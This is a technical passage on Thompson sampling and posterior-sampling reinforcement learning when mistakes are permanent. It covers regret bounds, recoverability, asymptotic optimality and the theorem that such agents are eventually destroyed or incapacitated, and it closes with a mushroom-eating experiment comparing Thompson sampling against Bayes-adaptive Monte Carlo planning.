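The last row shows the Bayes-optimal policy for these numbers. It runs dangerous experiments at the end of an episode, when there is little reward left to lose. PSRL never does this, for the same reason that it never chose to inspect. In the first column it does worse than optimism. Half of its regret comes from walking into traps, as the optimist does, and the other half comes from episodes in which it stays outside a good room because it drew the wrong hypothesis.

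The general bound is very loose here. For three states, two actions and episodes of 100 steps, the bound with the constants from the paper's proof does not improve on the trivial regret limit of 1 per step until about 110 million steps. PSRL's actual average regret in the first column levels off at 90.

In the second column, an agent that finds the trap at the start of an episode loses 100,050 before the restart. As in the bandit case, the bound grows with the range of possible rewards, here by a factor of 1,001. A restart limits how long a disaster lasts, but not how much the agent loses at each step. The restart also has to undo the damage, and moving a real robot back to its starting position does not mend a broken arm.

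### Learning without restarts

Many tasks never restart. Without restarts, a PSRL agent has no obvious moment to draw a new hypothesis, and nothing brings it back from a bad state. Researchers have addressed the first problem with rules for when to redraw, and the second with assumptions about the environment.

Osband and colleagues simulated one redrawing rule, under which the agent draws again whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. The test environment was RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left, with the current, always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right, against the current, often fails but eventually leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps without restarts, PSRL had a total regret of 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar theoretical guarantee. With a restart every 20 steps,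 PSRL's regret was 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260.

These are large differences, but RiverSwim has no trap. The current will always carry the agent back to the first state, so it can start again without a reset.

The paper also claims that, even without restarts, PSRL has bounded regret against every policy that works over a horizon of $\tau$ steps or fewer. The locked door is a counterexample unless the comparison starts from the agent's current state. Over any horizon, staying in the first room earns 0.5 per step, while an agent in the trap earns nothing.

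In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017) gave a proof for a method with no restarts. Their agent still works in episodes, but when an episode ends, the agent stays in its current state and only draws a new hypothesis. An episode ends when the doubling rule applies or when it has become one step longer than the previous one.

The proof depends on the second condition. The proof swaps the true MDP for the drawn one, which is valid only for quantities that the agent could compute before the draw. Under the doubling rule alone, an episode's length depends on where the drawn policy takes the agent, and therefore on the draw. With the second condition, an episode can be at most one step longer than the previous one, whose length the agent knows when it draws. In 2016, Osband and Van Roy pointed out a mistake in an earlier proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and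 Szepesvári for a method that used only the doubling rule.

### What replaces the restart

To limit the damage from a bad state, Ouyang and colleagues assume that every MDP with any weight in the prior is weakly communicating. This means that the states fall into two groups. In the main group, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The agent eventually leaves the remaining states for good, whatever policy it follows.

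In such an MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Call it $g$. Ouyang and colleagues work with costs, but in terms of rewards the optimal policy satisfies

$$g + v(s) = \max_a\left[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

Here $v(s)$ measures the head start that state $s$ gives. The span $H$ is an upper limit on the difference between the best and worst head starts, so being in the wrong state can never cost more than $H$ in total. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove

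$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\le\; (H+1)\sqrt{2SAT\log T} + 49HS\sqrt{AT\log(AT)}$$

In this proof, the span $H$ bounds the reward the agent can lose from an error, because the agent can find its way back. The proof for PSRL used the episode length $\tau$ as the bound, because the episode would end.

A leaky trap shows what happens as the way back gets longer. Let the trap behind the door pay 0 and release the agent into the first room with probability $\varepsilon$ on each step. An agent inside loses 0.5 per step compared with one outside, and it waits $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, so the difference in head start is

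$$v(\text{first room}) - v(\text{trap}) = \frac{0.5}{\varepsilon}$$

If the agent takes a thousand steps on average to escape the trap, $H$ must be at least 500, and if it takes a million, $H$ must be at least 500,000. The number of steps needed before the bound becomes informative grows roughly with the square of $H$, so it becomes about a million times larger when escape takes a thousand times longer.

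The argument fails at $\varepsilon = 0$. The best average reward is 0.5 from the first room and 0 from the trap, so no single $g$ solves the equation above for both states, and the proof no longer bounds how much reward the agent can lose by being in the wrong state. The assumption rules out the locked door even when it leads to the better room, because the agent could stay in the first room forever but could never return after leaving. The assumption also covers the whole prior, so the theorem doesn't apply if even one hypothesis with a probability of one in a million contains a permanent trap. Deleting that hypothesis makes the prior satisfy the assumption, but if the trap is real, the prior is then misspecified.

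Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, aim for a stronger guarantee, one that holds for each environment separately instead of on average over a prior. They too need the agent to be able to return to earlier states, so they require a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other, with a finite diameter. The diameter is the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The algorithm doesn't need the diameter as an input, but a trap makes the diameter infinite.

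The door also causes trouble without restarts because staying in the first room teaches the agent nothing. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, study this problem in business settings. In one of their examples, a manager decides whether to open or close a queue without knowing how often customers arrive, and doesn't see arrivals while the queue is closed. Thompson sampling still works there because opening an empty queue is best under every hypothesis, and the queue keeps returning to empty. Their general result requires a state that the agent regularly returns to and where the best action under every hypothesis is informative. The first room doesn't meet this condition, even before accounting for a trap's effect on later returns, because the best action if the door leads to a trap is to stay, which is uninformative.

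The issue does not arise in bandits, because a bandit has only one state. Qu and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under a mild condition on the rewards, the squares of Thompson sampling's expected regret in each round have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds. An agent locked in the trap adds 0.25 to such a sum on every step, compared with one that stayed in the first room, so its sum is infinite.

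### Residual regret

If a mistake is permanent, ordinary regret keeps growing after the agent has learned everything. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent picks A or B at the start and can never switch. If it picks correctly, it earns 1 in every later period, and otherwise it earns 0 forever. The agent learns whether it chose correctly from the first reward. But if it assigns prior probability $p$ to the truth, its expected undiscounted regret after $n$ periods is $(n-1)(1-p)$, which grows linearly. In a variant where the reward for a correct choice rises every period, regret grows faster than linearly.

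This is a fair complaint about regret. With equal prior probabilities, no agent can do better than guess, so every policy in the example has linear regret, even the Bayes-optimal one. Regret therefore doesn't help us choose between policies there.

Adelman and colleagues therefore split regret at some period $n$ into three parts. One part is the reward already lost before period $n$. Another, which they call state regret, is the future reward the agent will lose because its past actions have left it in a worse state than the informed agent would be in. The remaining part is residual regret:

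$$\text{residual regret}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(X_n)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{TS}}(X_n)\big]$$

$X_n$ is the state that Thompson sampling has reached by period $n$. $V^*$ is the value of acting optimally from there with full knowledge of the environment, and $V^{\text{TS}}$ is the value of continuing with Thompson sampling. The difference between them, the residual regret, is the only part of the regret that the agent can still control. In another example, the agent commits to a branch where the highest possible reward is 0.5 per step, while the other branch would have given 1. It soon learns to collect the 0.5, and from then on its residual regret is zero, although it still gets 0.5 less per step than it could have on the other branch.

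Residual regret can tell a designer whether an agent is still making avoidable mistakes. It cannot tell the designer whether the agent has stopped because it learned to avoid the trap or because it is already inside. The original locked door, with no restarts, a discount factor of 0.99 and a new draw at every step, makes this concrete. Suppose the door really does lead to a trap that pays 0, and the agent starts with a 90 per cent belief that it does. On the scale where a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, Thompson sampling's expected residual regret after $n$ steps is

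$$0.459 \times 0.9^{n}$$

Residual regret falls exponentially, to less than 0.005 after 44 steps, even though an agent in the first room learns nothing. The factor $0.9^n$ is the probability that the agent has not yet opened the door. A fall this fast would normally be a sign of fast learning, but here it happens because more and more agents are in the trap, where knowing the truth would not help them. Over the same 44 steps, state regret rises from 0 to 0.495, so the loss has moved from residual regret to state regret.

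Residual regret can also reverse the ranking of policies by expected return. Never opening the door has the highest expected return of the three policies, but its residual regret, averaged over both hypotheses, is 0.05 at every step, because one door in ten leads to a better room that the agent could still enter. The optimist's residual regret is zero from the second step onwards. Thompson sampling's drops below 0.05 after 21 steps, by which time 89 per cent of the agents have opened the door. A designer who cares about traps needs to check state regret as well as residual regret.

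Adelman and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's expected residual regret converges to zero exponentially fast under two main conditions. Every action in every state must help distinguish the hypotheses, so that the agent learns the truth whatever it does. Every transition must also have a positive probability density under every hypothesis, which excludes states that the agent cannot leave. The theorem therefore does not apply to their own example of the choice between A and B. They acknowledge both restrictions and suggest studying more general environments.

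## Posterior sampling when mistakes are permanent

The guarantees for PSRL assume either that the environment restarts or that the agent can recover from every bad state. Leike and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs neither assumption, for the version of Thompson sampling that keeps each sampled hypothesis for an effective horizon. Their theorem holds even in environments with many traps, but its standard of success is weak enough that an agent can meet it by falling into a trap.

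### Any countable class of environments

An environment in this setting is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. It need not be an MDP. It may contain things the agent cannot see, change over time, or react to something the agent did a million steps ago. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The class of hypotheses must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true environment must have positive prior probability. The environments that a computer program could simulate form a countable class, so the agent can start out knowing very little.

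The agent redraws when only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discounted future remains. The designer shrinks $\varepsilon_t$ towards zero, so the agent keeps its draws for longer over time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it keeps a draw for 299 steps when $\varepsilon_t$ is 5 per cent, 459 steps at 1 per cent and 688 steps at 0.1 per cent.

The theorem is that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\text{TS}}_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

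Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The shrinking quantity is Adelman and colleagues' residual regret, which is the gap between the best value still attainable, $V^*_\mu$, and the agent's own value. Leike and colleagues call this property asymptotic optimality in mean. Their result allows states that the agent cannot leave, which Adelman and colleagues' theorem excluded, but it gives no rate of convergence.

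The theorem holds for each environment separately, even those the agent gave a tiny prior probability, whereas the bound for PSRL was an average over the prior.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from the fact that the posterior probability of the true environment does not fall to zero, because the true environment generates the evidence. The posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses also converge, because they are bounded and the agent's best forecast of each one's next value is its current value. Once they have nearly converged, the surviving hypotheses must almost agree about what will happen to an agent that follows Thompson sampling. Otherwise, new observations would favour some of them over others, and the probabilities would still be changing.

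Each surviving hypothesis keeps some minimum probability, so a Thompson sampling agent always has at least a fixed chance of drawing it and following its optimal policy. If two surviving hypotheses predicted different results for that policy, the agent would discover the difference by following it. The surviving hypotheses must therefore predict nearly the same results for one another's optimal policies.

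Let $\rho$ be the drawn hypothesis and $\mu$ the truth, and write $\pi_\rho$ and $\pi_\mu$ for their optimal policies. Then

$$V_\mu(\pi_\mu) \approx V_\rho(\pi_\mu) \le V_\rho(\pi_\rho) \approx V_\mu(\pi_\rho)$$

The two approximate equalities come from the agreement just described, and the inequality holds because $\pi_\rho$ is the best policy for $\rho$. The drawn policy therefore earns almost as much in the true environment as the best policy does. The agent only has to discard the hypotheses whose optimal policies would reveal an error, and it can do this without identifying the true environment.

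Keeping each sampled hypothesis for a full horizon matters because some hypotheses predict a reward only after a long unbroken sequence of actions, and an agent that switched hypotheses halfway through would never test them.

The agent keeps making mistakes even in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between $V^*$ and the agent's value to go to zero with probability one. The weak version requires only the average of the gap over time to go to zero, so the agent may make infinitely many serious errors if they become rare enough. The paper proves that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least for computable discount functions.

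Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal either, as Leike and colleagues show with an example. One action gives a reward of 1/2 on every step. A second route takes two steps with no reward, and for each number $k$ there is a hypothesis that this route leads to a reward of 1 from step $k$ onwards. In truth it never does. A failed test rules out every $k$ up to the present but leaves infinitely many later ones, so the agent never stops testing the route. Halfway through each test it would do better to turn back, but it continues because it is committed to the hypothesis it drew. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it loses about 0.005 in value each time. The agent is still optimal in mean because the tests become rarer.

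### How a trapped agent counts as optimal

At the locked door, with a 90 per cent probability of a trap that pays 0, asymptotic optimality ranks the policies like this:

| Policy | Lasting gap if the door leads to the trap | Lasting gap if it leads to the better room | Asymptotically optimal | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Never open | 0 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw each step | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.13 |
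| Open at once | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.10 |

Only the Bayes-optimal policy fails. It stays out, so if the better room is there, it forever earns 0.5 less than it still could. The other two policies succeed under both hypotheses, because an agent inside the trap has no better action available. A worse trap would lower their expected values and leave the other columns unchanged.

Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to stay out of a trap. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps, since any of them might contain a hidden treasure. Lattimore and Hutter had noted in 2011 that, under their definitions, an agent would count as optimal even after it had walked into an inescapable "hell" state. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shorter version of their later paper, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues state the conclusion as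 an informal impossibility result: in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. They add that any finite stretch at the beginning is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still qualify.

### Recoverability

To get a guarantee about regret, Leike and colleagues have to exclude traps from the true environment. They call an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

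$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The definition of recoverability compares two agents in the same environment. One acts optimally from the start, while the other follows the worst possible policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects at step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

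A door that leads to the trap fails this test, because one agent can expect 0.5 per step and the other 0, however late they are compared. A door that leads to the better room passes, because an agent that has waited a thousand steps can still walk through it and earn 1 on every later step. The assumption of Ouyang and colleagues excluded both doors and applied to every hypothesis in the prior. Recoverability only has to hold in the true environment, so the agent may keep hypotheses that contain traps as long as they are false.

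If the true environment is recoverable and the discount function meets some mild conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average regret per step goes to zero. The proof connects the best the agent could do from its current position with the best it could have done from the beginning. These two values converge in a recoverable environment, but they stay 0.5 apart in the trap, where regret grows by 0.5 per step.

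Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose it can earn a reward of 0.5 per step forever, or 1 per step for 200 steps and then nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first option is worth 0.50 and the second about 0.87, so the agent takes the second. Regret is undiscounted, so it rises by 0.5 on every step after the 200th.

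Discounting also makes recoverability harder to satisfy. The leaky trap releases the agent into the first room after a thousand steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of being inside is about 0.045 and the value of being outside is at least 0.5. That difference does not shrink over time, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent always gets out. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, the value inside is about 0.495, because a thousand steps matter little to such a patient agent. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend discount functions that make the agent more patient over time, such as $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. With this function, the agent's horizon, measured as the number of steps that hold 95 per cent of the remaining discount weight, is about 610 at step 10,000 and about 6,000 at step one million. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states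 are recoverable under any discount function whose horizon grows without limit.

### Searching for a slightly better arm

Thompson sampling can explore too much even when no mistake is permanent. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with $n+1$ arms in which the agent knows that the first arm pays $1-\varepsilon$. One of the other $n$ arms pays 1, with each equally likely to be that arm, and the rest pay 0.

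Let $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known arm, because trying an unknown arm would lose nearly a full point with probability 0.99 and gain only 0.001 points per step with probability 0.01. Over 100 steps, its regret is $\varepsilon n = 0.1$.

Thompson sampling never pulls the known arm, because under every hypothesis some other arm is better. It tries about $n/2$ unknown arms, one at a time, before it finds the good one, so its regret is about 50, or 500 times that of the Bayes-optimal agent. Its discounted value is 0.63, compared with 0.999 for the Bayes-optimal agent. These figures assume that the agent draws a new hypothesis after every pull. If it kept each draw for an effective horizon of 299 steps, as in the theorem's version of the algorithm, it would pull each empty arm it tried 299 times.

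Thompson sampling loses nothing more once it has found the good arm, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.001 per step, so of the two only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here. Their total losses are equal after about 50,000 steps, and Thompson sampling's total is lower from then on.

Thompson sampling's eventual lead is a poor argument for it, because a Bayes-optimal agent that gave enough weight to such distant rewards would also search. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, searching loses about 0.0005 in value and gains 0.001, so the Bayes-optimal agent searches. Thompson sampling searches in the same way at every discount factor, and would do so even if $\varepsilon$ were one in a billion. Its choices don't depend on how small the possible gain is in this bandit, just as they didn't depend on the size of the possible loss at the locked door.

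### When the mixture is itself a hypothesis

Leike and colleagues also describe a case in which a designer can make Thompson sampling as close to Bayes-optimal as they like. A Bayes-optimal agent averages its hypotheses into a single mixture and finds the best policy for that mixture, whereas Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each hypothesis and, in effect, averages the policies. If the class of hypotheses already contains the mixture, the designer can give it a prior probability close to 1. The agent then nearly always draws the mixture and follows its optimal policy, which is the Bayes-optimal policy. Evidence never changes the mixture's probability, because the mixture predicts each observation exactly as well as the agent's overall beliefs do.

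In the locked-door example, the mixture hypothesis is that a random mechanism sends nine in ten visitors to the trap. If this hypothesis has a probability of 99 per cent, and the two definite hypotheses share the remaining 1 per cent in the same proportions as before, the agent samples the better-room hypothesis only once in a thousand draws. The agent's value then rises from 0.13 to 0.46. If the mixture has a probability of 99.99 per cent, the value is 0.4996, almost the 0.50 of never opening the door.

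The theorem still applies to this agent, so the agent eventually opens the door with probability 1. The designer has only delayed the mistake until the discount factor makes rewards nearly worthless. The designer made the agent safer by building most of a Bayes-optimal planner into its prior, so the agent loses the main practical advantage of Thompson sampling, which is that each sampled hypothesis is easy to solve.

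### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, formalized the warning about traps as a theorem. It applies to any agent, whatever its algorithm, that is asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. The theorem assumes that there are no restarts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

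The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. It requires that the agent's value never approach 1, the highest possible. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it may not settle into a state where it gets almost the maximum nearly all the time. An agent in such a state would have no reason to explore further, because nothing could be better. In the locked-door example, the assumption holds if the door leads to the trap, where the best attainable value is 0.5, and fails if the door leads to the better room.

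Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time onwards, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up in a condition where it could not destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot that can no longer do so has lost most of its other abilities too.

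The proof rests on the Try Everything Lemma, by which an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries one such course of action only five times in one such situation. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, because it never makes the sixth attempt. In that other environment, a value of 1 is available infinitely often, but by the No Heaven Assumption the agent gets less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

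If each attempt at some course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives $N$ attempts with probability at most $0.99^N$. This bound is about 37 per cent for 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent for 1,000, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may neglect opportunities that arise more and more rarely. For them, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur in a fixed share of all steps. Cohen and colleagues put Thompson sampling in this group, although Leike and colleagues had proved optimality in mean and left open whether weak optimality also holds. The classification matters little here, because Cohen and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling tries everything in the lemma's sense whether or not there is a heaven. This is because, as with the door, the hypothesis that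 one more attempt brings paradise has a positive prior probability and only the attempt can refute it, so the agent eventually draws it.

Researchers knew long before 2020 that an agent designed for low regret in recoverable environments will fall into traps if they exist. Cohen and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality requires much less than low regret, because it disregards all past mistakes, but still dooms the agent. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

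How bad the theorem's two outcomes are depends on what counts as destruction and incapacitation. Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for every event. They admit that under a narrow definition, destruction might become inaccessible for some odd reason while the agent remains quite capable. An agent could also run a copy of itself on a second machine and continue there after the first fails. Incapacitation is therefore less clearly bad than its name suggests.

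### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, his idealised Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are all the computable environments, would be weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, proved that it is not, and extended the result to every fixed prior. AIXI does plan for what it will learn, despite the word "greedy" in the title. Lattimore and Hutter explain that Orseau's key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way.

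Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives either 0 forever, or 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the reward being 0 forever and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each step $i$, so earlier steps are more likely. The discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0 there is a 25 per cent chance that the second action already pays. Trying it once is worth

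$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That refutes every $i$ up to 100, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. One more try at any later step is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

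which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries the second action again. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent loses half a point per step from then on and never finds out.

Thompson sampling behaves differently with the same prior and keeps testing forever. After the failure at step 100, the chance that a draw recommends another test climbs towards 1 in 103 as time passes, so the agent is certain to test again eventually. If that test fails at step 1,000, the chance climbs towards 1 in 1,003, and another test is again certain.

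Suppose that, in the same example, every unrewarded test has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent and the second action never gives a reward. The Bayes-optimal agent makes its early tests, stops, and most likely survives. A Thompson sampling agent is destroyed with probability 1, but this may take a very long time. If it redraws at every step, it is typically between two and three times as old at each test as it was at the previous one. It reaches an even chance of destruction after 69 tests, or roughly $10^{30}$ steps. At the locked door, the same kind of agent needed ten steps on average. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers both cases but doesn't show which to expect in a given environment, so destruction with probability 1 may come almost at once or too late to matter.

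### Is Bayes-optimality the lesson?

Cohen and colleagues remark that AIXI may at some point judge further exploration not worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable in light of their theorem. They still conclude that an agent should leave exploration to a mentor. One reader asked Cohen why they didn't simply conclude that Bayes-optimality is preferable to asymptotic optimality.

Cohen replied that a mentor's guidance and Bayes-optimality go together, since the simplest agent for a mentor to guide is a Bayes-optimal one. Bayes-optimality alone guarantees too little, because how much the agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Cohen agreed that the Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than the asymptotically optimal agent does, but saw no grounds for calling its balance the right one.

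The reply is correct about the guarantee. In the locked-door example, staying out was right because the 90 per cent figure was accurate. An agent with a badly chosen prior could be Bayes-optimal under that prior and still walk into the trap, or refuse forever to open a harmless door. But a designer who learns that the trap is more likely or more harmful can change the prior or the rewards and expect a Bayes-optimal agent to stay out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent eventually goes in whatever the prior and rewards.

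Another reader doubted that the theorem matters in practice, because it concerns agents that must do well in every computable universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and nobody needs to explore for that possibility. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure the laws won't change, and that more ordinary kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does limit where the theorem applies. Someone who tries an unfamiliar dish is unsure whether it will taste good but quite sure that it isn't poisonous, and an agent with that kind of knowledge can explore a great deal without risking anything permanent. But the agent has that knowledge only if its prior or earlier experience has ruled out permanent harm, and an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can never rule it out.

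## The mushroom experiment: Thompson sampling against approximate Bayes-optimal planning

An unfamiliar mushroom, unlike an unfamiliar dish, may well be poisonous. *Better Optimism by Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) used mushrooms to compare Thompson sampling with an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. Both agents had the same statistical model and starting information, so any difference in the results comes from how they chose their actions.

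### The task

The experiment uses a public dataset that describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 attributes, such as smell and cap colour, and labels 51.8 per cent of them edible. The agent sees the attributes of one mushroom at a time and either eats it or moves on. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and moving on gives 0. A run lasts 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.97. The agent still has to move on after eating, so each mushroom it eats takes two steps and it can eat at most 75.

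If $p$ is the probability that a mushroom is edible, eating it has a positive expected reward when

$$5p - 15(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.75$$

About half the mushrooms are edible, so an agent that ate all of them would get a discounted return of about −78. One that ignored them all would get 0, and one that could always tell which were edible would get about 57.

The agent can find out whether a mushroom is edible only by eating it. A greedy Bayesian agent that starts with even odds never eats, because 0.5 is below the 0.75 threshold for eating, so it learns nothing and ends with a return of 0. To do better, an agent has to eat some mushrooms even though it expects an immediate loss.

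The agent also has to generalise, because there are about $10^{24}$ possible combinations of attributes and edibility. In the model, mushrooms come in an unknown number of kinds, each with its own typical attributes and its own chance of being edible. After $n$ mushrooms, the next one belongs to a new kind with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. Otherwise it belongs to a kind already seen, and common kinds are more likely. After 20 mushrooms, the chance of a new kind is 0.5 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 33 per cent if $\alpha$ is 10. The agent doesn't know $\alpha$ and has to estimate it along with everything else.

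### Two ways to judge a mushroom

In this model, a complete hypothesis fixes the attributes and edibility of every mushroom the agent will ever meet. Under any hypothesis a Thompson sampling agent draws, the mushroom in front of it is either certainly edible or certainly poisonous, so the 0.75 threshold makes no difference. If the mushroom has a 60 per cent posterior probability of being edible, the agent eats it on 60 per cent of draws and loses 3 points on average each time it does.

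The Bayes-optimal agent applies the threshold to the average over its whole posterior, and also counts what it would learn. Suppose $n$ more mushrooms will follow that are certain to be edible if this one is and poisonous if it isn't. Ignoring discounting, eating the first one is worth

$$5p - 15(1-p) + 5np$$

because an agent that survives the test with good news can eat all the others. This is positive when $p > 3/(4+n)$. The threshold is 0.75 for a one-off mushroom but only 0.30 if six more will follow. At $p = 0.6$, the agent should refuse a one-off mushroom but try it if at least two more are coming.

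Thompson sampling eats with probability $p$ in all these cases. It eats one-off mushrooms too often and can eat common ones too rarely. At $p = 0.3$ with 20 more to follow, eating is worth 21 points, but the agent skips the mushroom seven times in ten.

### How the planner works

The calculation is much harder when mushrooms only partly resemble one another, because the planner has to consider every sequence of mushrooms, choices and outcomes. Guez, Silver and Dayan used an approximate method called Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), which Guez and colleagues had introduced in 2012. Before each real action, the planner simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a search tree, whose branches are the different sequences of actions and observations that could follow. It works like this:

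1. The planner draws one hypothesis from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a future in which that hypothesis is true. At each decision it chooses the action with the highest average return so far, plus a bonus for actions that earlier simulations rarely tried.
3. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it and finishes the run with a simple default policy.
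4. It uses the return from that run to update the average for each action the simulation took in the tree.
5. It draws another hypothesis and repeats the process until time runs out. The agent then takes the action with the highest average, observes the real outcome and updates its posterior.

BAMCP uses the same bonus as UCB, so it is optimistic within its simulations. Optimism is harmless there because a simulated poisoning only wastes computing time.

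BAMCP starts each simulation by drawing a hypothesis, as Thompson sampling does, but all its simulations share one tree. The tree contains only the simulated agent's actions and observations, and the planner chooses actions in it without using the drawn hypothesis. Thompson sampling can decide to eat a mushroom because it is edible under the hypothesis it drew, but BAMCP can't base that decision on a single draw.

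Consider the 60 per cent mushroom again, with two more of the same kind to follow. Out of 1,000 simulations that eat it, about 600 find it edible and 400 find it poisonous. The 600 continue along one branch, where every remaining hypothesis makes the next two mushrooms edible, and the planner learns to eat them for a total reward of 15. The other 400 continue along a separate branch, where it learns to leave the next two alone and the total stays at −15. The average return from eating is

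$$\frac{600 \times 15 - 400 \times 15}{1000} = 3$$

so the agent eats. This is the same value that the formula gives, although the planner never applied Bayes' rule inside the tree. The simulated outcomes sorted the hypotheses into the right branches.

Guez and colleagues call this technique root sampling because the planner draws hypotheses only at the root of the tree. They prove that the simulations reaching any later point in the tree contain hypotheses in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The proof requires the planner to choose actions independently of the drawn hypothesis. Because the bonus ensures that simulations keep trying every action, the averages converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. A small error remains because the planner cuts off each simulation once discounting has made later rewards negligible.

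The proof doesn't give a limit on how many simulations this takes. The 2012 paper compared BAMCP with the exact solution in a bandit with a discount factor of 0.95, where one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. If the agent's beliefs about the second arm are equivalent to 17 successes and 19 failures, that arm's expected reward is 0.472, but its total value is 10.088, against 10.084 for the safe arm, because of what the agent may learn from trying it. BAMCP needs many simulations to choose correctly when the values are this close, though a wrong choice then reduces the expected total reward very little.

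Simulation still takes a lot of computation. In one of the 2014 experiments, BAMCP ran 60,000 simulations for each action, or 7.2 million to choose 120 actions. A Thompson sampling agent that redraws at every step needs 120 draws, though it must also find the best policy for each. BAMCP saves some work by generating only the parts of a hypothesis that a simulation reaches, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. The mushroom task needs this shortcut because each hypothesis describes an endless series of mushrooms. In *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues later used a learned function to share value estimates between similar beliefs, so that the planner needn't evaluate each one from scratch.

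### Results

BAMCP had a positive average return over 50 runs, even when it started with no labelled mushrooms. Within 150 steps, its gains therefore outweighed the losses from its early experiments. Thompson sampling did worse with the same model.

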